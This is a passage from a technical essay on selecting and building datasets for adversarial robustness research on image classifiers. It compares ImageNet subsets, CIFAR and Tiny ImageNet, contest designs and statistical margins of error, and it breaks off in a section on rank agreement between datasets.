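In 2017 Google Brain ran a contest between attacks and defences at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give three requirements for its data:

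- The dataset had to be large enough and the problem non-trivial, so that the contest would be interesting.
- The problem had to be well known, so that entrants could reuse existing classifiers and spend their time on attacks and defences.
- The images had to be new, because entrants might have fitted their methods too closely to a familiar test set.

The organisers met all three by collecting new photographs for ImageNet's existing classes. They labelled them with a ready-made ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. This method probably favours easy pictures, since a photograph that the classifier got wrong would have failed the check. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

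The following year's contest used Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of intermediate difficulty, for training, and the organisers again collected secret test images. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that ImageNet's computational demands would have limited who could enter, while CIFAR-10 images are so small that even people often struggle to recognise them.

Even so, testing required a lot of computation. Running 100 attacks against 100 defences on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, takes two billion queries. At 40 milliseconds each, that is about 925 GPU-days. The organisers cut this to at most 82 by dropping the weaker half of the entries after ten images, half of the rest after another 20, and so on. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had planned for 4,500 test images in the contest proposal, but the final set had 600.

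Researchers outside contests also value familiar datasets. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) compared nine defences and chose CIFAR-10 partly because seven of the nine already had settings for it. They added Fashion-MNIST because many of the defences were not designed for it, and because every defence might have done well on an easier dataset such as MNIST.

### Bird or bicycle

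Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture at all. Under a small perturbation budget, the altered picture simply keeps the label of the original. Without a budget there may be no original, so people have to judge every submission. Brown and colleagues therefore wanted a task with three properties:

- People can reliably label any image. Otherwise attackers and defenders would argue about whether the network had made a mistake.
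- Ordinary machine learning can reach perfect accuracy on clean test images, so any remaining errors are due to the attack.
- Hand-written rules cannot solve the task. If they could, the organisers would have to require machine learning, and the best entries would probably cluster at the edge of whatever definition they chose.

Under adversarial attack, MNIST partly fails the last criterion, because a hand-written rule that rounds every pixel to black or white gives an ordinary network much of its robustness.

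One benchmark task is to tell birds from bicycles in images from OpenImages, a public photograph collection. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the TRADES loss, reports that the dataset has 30,000 images of 224×224 pixels.

At least three people had to review each picture that an attacker submitted. A reviewer first answered whether the picture contained a bird or any depiction of one, then answered the same question about bicycles. The possible answers were "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two degrees of uncertainty. "Definitely" meant that the reviewer was confident nobody else would guess the opposite. If one object was definitely absent and the other might be present, the reviewer marked the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answered whether it was complete, unobstructed and real.

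An image qualified only if every reviewer said "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. The object also had to fill at least half the image, with no part of it cut off or hidden. Paintings, toys and sculptures were excluded, but photorealistic computer renderings were allowed.

Defenders had to publish their code and trained networks. A network could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. A single confident mistake on a valid image would break the defence. The first defence to go unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

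Before the contest, the organisers held a warm-up with fixed attacks. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these scores, with each network allowed to abstain on 20% of the images:

| Network | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, undefended | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
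| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scores on the warm-up reached the maximum in about 15 months, but a perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had themselves built a useless defence that stopped both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ attack by adding random noise to the image and rounding the network's outputs to 0 or 1.

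The contest seems never to have started. In April 2020, according to a copy of the project page indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch. A later listing of the repository, updated in December 2025, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last code change. So there is no contest result to show whether the defence with perfect scores would have withstood attackers who could submit anything.

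### Photographs that already look altered

Attackers without a pixel budget can also recolour a wall or change a texture, hoping that nobody will notice. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) present a method in *SCOOTER* for testing whether people notice such changes. They considered reusing the NIPS 2017 images but rejected them for three reasons. Some already had watermarks, filters or artificial backgrounds, so people might think an untouched picture had been modified. The network under attack should also classify every original easily, because otherwise some attacks would succeed with little or no effort. Finally, images in existing datasets tend to have the same width and height, unlike real photographs.

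Fazlija's group selected a subset of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They first used another team's corrected labels to remove images that showed no ImageNet object or more than one. One rejected image shows a teddy bear in a cradle. If an attack changes the network's answer from "cradle" to "teddy bear", the answer is still right. This step removed 10,606 images, 21% of the set.

They then kept up to five images per class that their target network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, classified correctly with the highest confidence. This left 4,951 images. They inspected these by hand, aiming for three clean images per class, and ended up with 2,966. The three easiest images were usable as they stood in only 447 of the 1,000 classes.

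Choosing images that one network classifies easily makes sense for a study of what people notice, but it would be a poor way to compare defences because the selection favours that network.

### A working list

Together with the earlier evidence on label errors, artefacts and costs, these cases suggest seven criteria:

| Criterion | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|
| Valid labels under attack | A network loses points on pictures that no longer clearly show the labelled object |
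| High clean accuracy | Ordinary mistakes get mixed up with failures of robustness |
| Headroom | Good and mediocre methods get nearly the same score |
| Affordable repetition | A lucky training run looks like a better method |
| Likeness to the target | A method wins by exploiting an artefact that the target images lack |
| Comparability with earlier work | Nobody can tell whether a score is good |
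| Large enough test set | The ranking depends on which images happened to be in the test |

The number of training runs a study needs depends on what it measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, meaning proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. Across ten training seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst networks. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, where clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%.

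Robust accuracy under attack may vary less between training seeds than certified robustness does, but fast adversarial training can collapse with one seed and work with another. The randomness in the attack matters much less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, and each network's score barely changed. Extra computing time is therefore better used to repeat the training than to repeat the test.

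For the size of the test set, a rough calculation is enough. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two networks are tested on the same images, only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the difference between their scores. If these images make up a share $d$ of the test set and the scores are similar, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The table gives 95% margins for $p=50\%$ and $d=10\%$.

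| Test images | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.3 points |

ImageNet-100 has 5,000 test images, and RobustBench uses the same number for ImageNet. At that size, a lead of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

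Results are comparable only if they use the same images and the same attack, and both can differ even when the names match. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* uses a version of ImageNet-100 with 126,689 training images, while *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable classifiers, reports approximately 128,000, so the two versions may not contain the same classes. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports AutoAttack scores on ImageNet-100, but describes AutoAttack as PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two improved versions of PGD. The standard set has FAB and Square Attack in place of the first two. If the description is accurate, the scores come from a different test than the one RobustBench uses.

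The same paper tests variations of its method on ImageNet-100, on the grounds that earlier studies had shown the subset to be representative of ImageNet. *AIM* describes the subset only as quicker to train on but still diverse and challenging. A subset can represent ImageNet well for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness, so researchers need to check that it is representative for the quantity they are measuring.

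### Where the criteria conflict

Researchers can compare scores more easily when a benchmark uses familiar images, but unseen images prevent overfitting to the test set. Both NIPS contests gained some of each benefit by keeping a familiar training set and collecting new test images. However, scores on new images are not comparable with published ones, and the images do not stay new. According to Fazlija and colleagues, by 2025 researchers in the field mostly used the NIPS 2017 images.

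Selecting images for clear labels can make a dataset less realistic. The bird-or-bicycle rules exclude partly hidden bicycles, which often appear in images from a car's camera. Removing ImageNet photographs with several objects also reduces realism, because ordinary scenes usually contain more than one. Careful checking also shrinks the test set, which makes scores less precise. With 2,966 images, a single score near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

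Researchers disagree about whether a dataset should be hard on clean images. Brown and colleagues wanted perfect clean accuracy, while Mahmood and colleagues considered it an advantage of CIFAR-10 that ResNets do not often exceed 94% on it. *AIM* also uses ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet with ten similar dog breeds, because it takes little compute but is harder than a random subset of the same size. Brown's position seems better for robustness research, because a network that confuses two terriers after an attack may simply be bad at telling terriers apart. The most useful room for improvement is on images that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly when clean but defended networks still get wrong under attack. CIFAR-10 does well by this standard. Its main weaknesses are that its images do not closely resemble large photographs and that some labels may no longer be correct after an attack.

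### Choosing with a budget of 100 runs

Carlini and colleagues argue that a study's purpose should determine how researchers evaluate it. The purpose should also determine which dataset they choose. Suppose a group has about 2,700 GPU hours, or four weeks on a machine with four GPUs. Based on the earlier estimates, that is enough for 100 adversarial training runs on ImageNet-100, with a ten-step attack and 15 epochs each.

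| Dataset | Runs within the budget | Clean accuracy of ordinary networks | Test images | On RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 4,400 | 99.5% | 10,000 | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | about 4,400 | 96.1% | 10,000 | yes |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 79–83% | 5,000 | no |
| ImageNet | 10 | 91.0% | 50,000 | yes |

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the ImageNet-100 accuracies for four common architectures. The other accuracies are the best published results, so part of the gap comes from better networks and training.

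If the group has invented a new training method, it needs a fair comparison with competing methods. With four competing methods, it could try five settings for each of the five methods (25 runs), then train each method at its best setting with three seeds (15 runs). The group could do all 40 runs on ImageNet-100 and still have time for six on full ImageNet, enough to train the new method and its strongest competitor with three seeds each. Repeating the 40 runs on CIFAR-10 would take less time than one more run on ImageNet-100 and would give scores to compare with those on RobustBench.

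Using only CIFAR-10 would allow thousands of runs, but runs beyond the first few dozen would add little to this comparison. Using only full ImageNet would allow two runs per method and no tuning. A sensible rule is to exclude datasets on which the planned comparison would exceed the budget, then choose the remaining one most like the target. A tenth of the budget would not cover the 40 runs on ImageNet-100. Judging by pixel counts, it would cover them on Tiny ImageNet and leave time for six runs on ImageNet-100.

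Headroom and leaderboard scores hardly matter in a study of mechanisms, because the aim is not to beat earlier results, but the time needed to train many networks does matter. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, which examines whether robust networks resemble one another, trains four architectures on ImageNet-100 at each of five perturbation budgets, one of them zero. Training 20 such networks would take at most a fifth of the group's compute budget on ImageNet-100, but up to twice the full budget on ImageNet.

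A more important criterion is whether the researchers can vary the suspected cause and hold everything else fixed. To study the effect of pixel values, they could edit CIFAR-10 images, as Ding's group did. To study the effect of resolution, they need large photographs that they can shrink.

A group testing a new attack may not need to train anything, because it can download defended networks. Full ImageNet is then the natural choice. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tests an attack on eleven networks with three seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2% for any one network and 0.3% for the average, so three seeds were probably enough.

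The main constraint is now the time per image. In that paper's comparison, the fastest attack on a ResNet-50 took 0.09 seconds per image on an L40 GPU, and the slowest, ACA, took 115.3 seconds. At those speeds, attacking 5,000 images takes under eight minutes with the fastest attack and 160 hours with ACA. A group working with slow attacks may have to use fewer test images and accept wider margins of error.

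If the attack changes colours or shapes without a pixel budget, the original label may no longer match the altered picture, so people also have to check the results. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that human ratings alone cost about $293 per attack. For such attacks, a few thousand carefully screened photographs would be more useful than the full validation set.

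## How intermediate datasets are built and what each one keeps

Researchers make ImageNet smaller by dropping classes, merging classes or shrinking the images, sometimes in combination. Others use CIFAR-100, which is already small. Full ImageNet has large images, many closely related classes and a lot of training data, all of which affect robust accuracy. Every intermediate dataset lacks at least one of these. The third premise, that an intermediate dataset keeps the features of ImageNet that matter for robustness, therefore does not fully hold.

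| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images per class | Separation of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 224×224 crops | 1,000 | 732–1,300 | Mixed, with 118 dog breeds |
| ImageNet-100 | 224×224 crops | 100 | about 1,280 | Mixed, with about a dozen dog breeds |
| Imagenette | 224×224 crops | 10 | about 950 | Very different things |
| Imagewoof | 224×224 crops | 10 | about 900 | All dogs |
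| Restricted ImageNet | 224×224 crops | 9 | about 3,800 (frogs) to 151,000 (dogs) | Broad animal groups |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 500 | Mixed |
| Downsampled ImageNet | 64×64 or smaller | 1,000 | 732–1,300 | Same as ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 500 | 20 groups of five related classes |

The figures for ImageNet-100 and Restricted ImageNet assume that each original class has the average of 1,281 images.

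### Dropping classes: ImageNet-100

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used ImageNet-100 because adversarial training on large images takes so much computation. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that links related concepts and gives each one an ID number. Kang and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by ID and kept every tenth one.

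Taking every tenth class roughly preserves the mixture of classes, because related classes tend to have neighbouring IDs. The dog breeds form one unbroken run of 118, so 11 or 12 of them remain among the 100 classes, about the same share as in full ImageNet. But each breed loses about nine-tenths of its lookalikes, so an attacker who wants a beagle misclassified as another breed has about ten to choose from, compared with 117 in the full set.

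ImageNet-100 keeps 100 of ImageNet's classes with the same photographs and number of images per class, so it has a tenth as many training images in total. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 that reached 86.7% clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on full ImageNet scored 94.2% on the same 100 classes when they ignored its outputs for the other 900. Its error rate was 5.8%, compared with 13.3% for the first network, so more than half of the first network's mistakes came from its training and not from the difficulty of the images. Some of the difference may be due to longer training, since an epoch of full ImageNet contains ten times as many updates. Either way, a network trained on ImageNet-100 is less accurate than is possible on those 100 classes, and a shortage of data usually hurts robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

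Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 only gradually:

| Largest $\ell_\infty$ change in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 86.7% |
| 1/255 | 86.2% |
| 4/255 | 83.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% |
| 32/255 | 70.8% |

At 4/255 the loss is 2.8 percentage points. On full ImageNet it is about 12 points, from about 76% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 64% for the one that Wang, Mo and colleagues trained adversarially at 4/255. The smaller number of classes probably explains part of the difference, but Kang's training attack was also weaker. It targeted one randomly chosen wrong label per image, and each attack used a random budget between zero and the maximum.

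They report 84.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255, the highest among their adversarially trained networks at that budget. The test attack took 200 steps but again aimed at a random wrong label. Making a network label a beagle as "church" is harder than making it choose the nearest breed, so this score is not comparable with those on RobustBench.

The name "ImageNet-100" refers to more than one dataset. Papers report different image counts, and researchers in self-supervised learning commonly use 100 classes picked at random. A random draw contains about 12 dog breeds on average but could easily contain as few as 6 or as many as 18, so two versions could differ noticeably in how many similar classes an attacker can exploit. All four architectures in the study of robustness and universality also had lower clean accuracy than Kang's ResNet-50. Training may explain this, but readers can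 rule out a difference in classes only if both papers publish their class lists.

Another way to reach a similar size is to keep every class and discard images. ImageNet-LT, which *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (2022) uses, has about 115,800 images from all 1,000 classes, including all 118 dog breeds. This makes it slightly smaller than ImageNet-100. However, it is meant for research on unbalanced data, so its classes have between 5 and 1,280 images each, with an average of 116, which is very little for adversarial training.

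### Ten easy classes or ten dogs

Imagenette and Imagewoof each keep only ten ImageNet classes. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made them so people could quickly check whether a training idea works. Imagenette's classes have little in common and include a tench (a fish), a church, a chainsaw, a golf ball and a parachute. Imagewoof's classes are all dogs.

Imagenette and Imagewoof both keep full-size photographs and have nearly the same number of training images, so running the same experiment on both shows how much class similarity matters while little else changes. Neither is a good substitute for ImageNet on its own. An attack on Imagenette has to make the model mistake a church for a parachute or something equally different, while an attack on full ImageNet can often succeed by making the model confuse two similar classes. Imagewoof has similar classes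 but lacks the very different ones that ImageNet also includes.

The small amount of data is a bigger problem for adversarial training. Imagenette has 9,469 training images, less than a fifth as many as CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks already overfit badly. A defence that mainly prevents overfitting could look better on Imagenette than it would on full ImageNet.

Most of the test images in Imagenette's current version come from ImageNet's training set. A network pretrained on ImageNet was therefore trained on those images and their labels, so its test score partly measures performance on training data. Imagenette has 3,925 test images, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, or 500 for ten classes, so at least 3,425 must come from the training set.

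RobustBench covers neither dataset, and there is no standard perturbation budget for them, so a robust accuracy on Imagenette is only useful when compared with other scores from the same paper.

### Merging classes: Restricted ImageNet

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reduced the number of classes differently, by merging similar ones into broad groups. They give two reasons for avoiding full ImageNet: the classification problem is hard in itself, and even ordinary training is expensive. The text of their paper mentions eight groups, but the list has nine:

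| New label | ImageNet class numbers | Original classes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 | 58.1% |
| Bird | 80–100 | 21 | 10.3% |
| Insect | 300–319 | 20 | 9.9% |
| Primate | 365–382 | 18 | 8.9% |
| Fish | 389–397 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Cat | 281–285 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 33–37 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Crab | 118–121 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Frog | 30–32 | 3 | 1.5% |

Restricted ImageNet keeps the full-size photographs from 203 classes, about 260,000 for training, and a lot of variety within each label. But it removes nearly all the fine distinctions. If an attack makes a network mistake a beagle for a foxhound, the answer is still "dog" and counts as correct. The dataset also leaves gaps between its groups. For example, it omits the twelve classes of wolves, foxes and similar animals that ImageNet numbers between the dogs and the cats.

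The effect on robust accuracy is very large. Researchers have adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet and another on full ImageNet, both against $\ell_2$ changes of length up to 3, and tested them with 20-step PGD at the same budget:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 98.0% | 92.4% | 81.9% |
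| ImageNet | 76.1% | 57.9% | 35.2% |

The attack overturned 11% of the adversarially trained network's correct answers on Restricted ImageNet and 39% on full ImageNet, although the resolution, architecture and budget were the same and the photographs came from the same collection. This is the clearest evidence that keeping the resolution does not preserve robust difficulty. Both accuracy and the attack's success depend heavily on which mistakes the labels allow.

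*Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) describes the higher clean accuracy as the benefit of Restricted ImageNet. This is reasonable for a study of what robust networks have learned, because a network that cannot classify clean images is a poor subject. However, the higher accuracy is a weakness when estimating how a defence would perform on full ImageNet.

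### What a constant guess of "dog" scores

Restricted ImageNet is badly unbalanced. Its test set has 50 ImageNet validation images for each original class it includes, 10,150 in total, and 5,900 of them show dogs. A classifier that always predicts "dog" therefore has a clean accuracy of 58.1%. Its robust accuracy is also 58.1% at any perturbation budget, because changing the image never changes the prediction.

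The robust accuracy of 81.9% is therefore less impressive than it looks. A network that classified every attacked dog correctly would need to classify only 57% of the other animals correctly to reach it. A robust accuracy of 50%, which would be respectable on CIFAR-10, is worse here than always guessing "dog". An easy fix is to average the accuracies of the nine labels, which lowers the score for always guessing "dog" to 11.1%.

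Balancing the dataset itself would mean discarding most of its images. The frog label covers only three of the original classes, so an evenly balanced version would keep three classes per label, or 27 of the 203. That would leave about 35,000 training images and 1,350 test images. With a test set of that size, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points.

Whether a paper used a balanced version depends on how its authors loaded the data. Mądry's research group publishes a software package called robustness. The ready-made Restricted ImageNet in its *robustness.datasets module* uses the class ranges in the table and has no balancing option. The package's *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* offers other merged sets in both unbalanced and balanced forms. One of them, living_9, also has nine groups of animals, but they include hoofed animals and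 reptiles. Another, mixed_10, adds cars, boats and fruit. Like Restricted ImageNet, these sets are meant to keep ImageNet's variety without requiring a model to choose among a thousand classes, but scores on them are not interchangeable with scores on Restricted ImageNet.

Unbalanced data is harmless in some studies. *Finding Biological Plausibility* used existing networks trained on Restricted ImageNet and acknowledged that the dataset is unbalanced. For its own experiments, it chose 100 test pictures from each of the nine groups, because people are better at telling dogs apart than fish and the researchers did not want that to influence the result.

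It is better to choose groups that are balanced from the start. *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2019) merged 100 ImageNet classes into ten groups of ten. Each group has between 12,758 and 13,000 training images and, in the one example the paper gives in full, 500 test images. Six of the groups are animals and four are not, as in CIFAR-10, and some pairs are deliberately similar, such as dogs and felines or fruit and vegetables. Always guessing the same group gives only 10% accuracy. The dataset has about as many images as ImageNet-100 and ten times as many per label, but it still removes the distinctions within each group.

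### Merging after training

Researchers can also train a network on all 1,000 classes and then merge its predictions into broader groups. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) does this with 16 groups that cover 207 ImageNet classes, to make the task easier while still allowing comparisons between ordinary ImageNet networks. This approach keeps the full amount of training data, unlike training on ImageNet-100, but it saves training time only if the networks already exist.

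The rule for merging classes can change the result. The obfuscation benchmark gives each group the average probability of its member classes. Suppose we applied this rule to Restricted ImageNet, and a network gave the 118 dog breeds a total probability of 90% and the five cats 10%. The average would be 0.76% for a dog breed and 2% for a cat, so the merged answer would be "cat", whereas adding up the probabilities would give "dog". Averaging removes the advantage dogs get from having so many classes, which makes sense if all groups are equally common, but they aren't in the unbalanced test set.

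*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) averages the raw output scores instead of the probabilities when it tests earlier defences on Restricted ImageNet. For its own method, it uses the score of the first class in each group, so the Chihuahua represents all 118 dog breeds. This probably hurts the new method more than it helps, but it means the new method and the earlier defences are scored differently.

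That comparison also used only 256 randomly chosen test images, because the attacks on the new method take so much computation. Such a sample contains about 149 dogs and four frogs on average, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The comparison can therefore reveal only very large differences between defences.

Restricted ImageNet has no standard perturbation budget either. Tsipras and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* used 4/255. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) trained networks at 0.005 and attacked them at 0.025, or about 6.4/255. It started from an ordinary network, trained it adversarially for only two epochs, and reported gains of two to three points for the new method. Training at one-fifth of the test budget is unusual, and the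 gain might disappear with longer training at the larger budget.

### Shrinking the pictures

Tiny ImageNet keeps 200 of ImageNet's classes and shrinks the images to 64×64 pixels, with 500 training images per class. It was originally used for student projects in a Stanford computer vision course. The test labels are not public, so researchers normally test on the 10,000 validation images.

It is popular in adversarial training because software written for CIFAR needs few changes to run on it. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained the same ResNet-18 in the same way on three datasets, with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 for 100 epochs. These are the results for standard adversarial training, with AutoAttack as the test:

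| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers overturned by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 44.28% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.26% | 21.26% | 64% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.33% | 16.42% | 67% |

A larger network helps only a little. A WideResNet-34-10, which takes about twelve times as much computation per image, reached 52.78% clean and 18.79% robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

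Models misclassify half of the clean Tiny ImageNet test images, so only about 5,000 of the 10,000 can be used to measure robustness. Robustness scores are low, but they still differ between methods. Gonçalves and colleagues tested eight add-on defences, including their own, and an unmodified network, each under three kinds of adversarial training. The 27 resulting ResNet-18 scores range from 13.8% to 19.0% on Tiny ImageNet, a spread of 5.1 points, compared with 5.9 points on CIFAR-10.

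Tiny ImageNet's usual perturbation budget is a less obvious flaw. The images come from ImageNet, where the customary budget is 4/255, but researchers usually attack them at 8/255, the customary budget for CIFAR. A Tiny ImageNet experiment therefore differs from a full ImageNet experiment in resolution, number of classes, amount of data and attack strength. If a defence does worse on one of the two, nobody can tell which of these four differences is responsible.

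A simple argument does settle one question about resolution. Suppose that each pixel of the small picture is the average of a block of pixels in the large one. A classifier for large pictures can always shrink its input first and then use a robust classifier for small pictures. An attacker who may change each large pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot change the average of a block by more than $\varepsilon$:

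$$\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i\right| \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $k$ is the number of pixels in the block and $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. The extra pixels therefore don't help the attacker. With the same photographs, labels and $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best attainable robust accuracy is at least as high on large pictures as on small ones, because shrinking can only discard information that a defence might have used. Real networks may still do worse on large pictures, because training does not necessarily find the best classifier.

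Downsampled ImageNet isolates the effect of resolution much better because it keeps all 1,000 classes and all 1.28 million training images and changes only their size, to 64×64, 32×32 or 16×16 pixels. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter released it in 2017 as an alternative to the CIFAR datasets. Lorenz and colleagues used shrunken copies of this kind to separate resolution from content in their detection experiment.

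An epoch of ImageNet downsampled to 64×64 involves about as many pixels as an epoch of ImageNet-100. ImageNet-100 keeps the detail in each picture but drops nine-tenths of the classes and images, while downsampled ImageNet keeps all the classes and images but loses detail. Downsampled ImageNet is the better stand-in for full ImageNet when a defence depends on plenty of data or on telling similar classes apart. ImageNet-100 is better for defences that work on fine texture and for architectures that need large inputs.

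Downsampling ImageNet removes details that many labels depend on. At 32×32 pixels, both people and networks have difficulty telling 118 dog breeds apart, and a small perturbation may remove the remaining evidence. Some of the apparent room for improvement could therefore be unattainable, as on CIFAR-10. RobustBench has no downsampled ImageNet category, so there is no standard robust score to aim for.

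### Merging and shrinking together

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) builds ImageNet-9 from the nine groups of Restricted ImageNet, using the 64×64 versions of the images "for computational feasibility". Adversarial training still took a lot of compute, so the paper uses a ResNet-20 on ImageNet-9 instead of the larger ResNet-50 it uses on CIFAR-10.

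Their ordinary ResNet-20 had 94.8% clean accuracy, and one trained against $\ell_2$ changes of length up to 0.5 had 82.9%. This 11.9-point loss is about twice the 5.6 points that the ResNet-50 lost on full-size Restricted ImageNet, even though the attack was weaker relative to the image size. Spread evenly, a change of length 0.5 moves each value of a 64×64 colour image by 0.45% of the range, while a change of length 3 moves each value of a 224×224 image by 0.77%. Shrinking the images may have made robust classification harder even with nine broad labels, but the smaller network could also explain the difference.

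Springer and colleagues asked whether the brittle patterns that attackers exploit are part of larger patterns that people recognise, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of a dog. They trained networks on images in which only brittle patterns helped predict the label, then tested them on images in which only robust patterns did. Accuracy on ImageNet-9 ranged from 21.8% to 31.4%. Because chance level is about 11.1%, Springer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pattern overlap.

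A uniformly random guess scores 11.1%, however unbalanced the test set is. But if ImageNet-9 has the same class proportions as Restricted ImageNet, a network that answers "dog" 30% of the time regardless of the image, and divides its other answers evenly among the other classes, would score 21%. This probably did not happen, because the training procedure reassigned the labels and did little to bias the networks towards "dog". Shuffling the networks' own answers among the test images and counting how many are correct by chance would still be a safer check. The CIFAR-10 half of the study avoids the problem because its ten classes are equally common.

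A dataset that combines the two steps keeps the variety of ImageNet's scenes and many images per label, but loses image detail and the fine distinctions between classes. It may be enough for a study of mechanisms, but it resembles full ImageNet less than a dataset made with either step alone.

### Adding classes at CIFAR size

CIFAR-100 keeps the similar classes that the merged sets remove. Its classes come in 20 groups of five, so nearly every image has four similar classes that an attacker can target. By contrast, *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) sorts the classes of CIFAR-10 into two broad groups, animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has lower resolution than ImageNet and fewer than half as many training images per class.

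Researchers usually choose CIFAR-100 because it lets them compare results with earlier work. Code and settings carry over from CIFAR-10, and many published defences have a CIFAR-100 score at 8/255. Gonçalves and colleagues, for instance, kept the settings of earlier papers to make the comparison fair. Their WideResNet-34-10 reached 62.71% clean and 23.70% robust accuracy with standard adversarial training. The best entries on RobustBench have robust accuracy about 20 percentage points higher.

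CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are closer in difficulty than you would expect from their sizes. In the ResNet-18 experiment, robust accuracy fell by 23 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but by only 4.8 points from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many classes and four times as many pixels per image. Both steps change more than one thing, but the results are consistent with the evidence from Restricted ImageNet that labels can matter more than image size.

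Researchers can use the 20 groups to check this without training a new model. They can attack a CIFAR-100 network as usual and count how often the wrong answer falls within the correct group of five. If most successful attacks stay within the group, such as by changing maple to oak, the low robust accuracy comes mainly from confusion between closely related classes, which a benchmark with a few broad labels would hide. A fair score for the 20 groups requires a second attack that targets labels outside the correct group, because the first attack succeeds with any wrong label.

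## Whether intermediate datasets rank robustness methods correctly

Every intermediate dataset lacks something that affects robust accuracy on full ImageNet. The fourth premise is that defences still rank in the same order on both, in which case someone choosing between defences could accept the omission.

### Measuring rank agreement

Suppose researchers train five methods on an intermediate dataset and again on full ImageNet, and measure these robust accuracies:

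| Method | Intermediate dataset | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 37% |
| B | 48% | 38% |
| C | 47% | 34% |
| D | 44% | 35% |
| E | 40% | 30% |

Five methods make ten pairs. The two datasets agree on which method is better in eight pairs and disagree in two, A against B and C against D. Kendall's $\tau$, a common measure of rank agreement, is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

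$$\tau=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.6$$

Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Spearman's coefficient, the main alternative, uses the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks. With $n$ methods it is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

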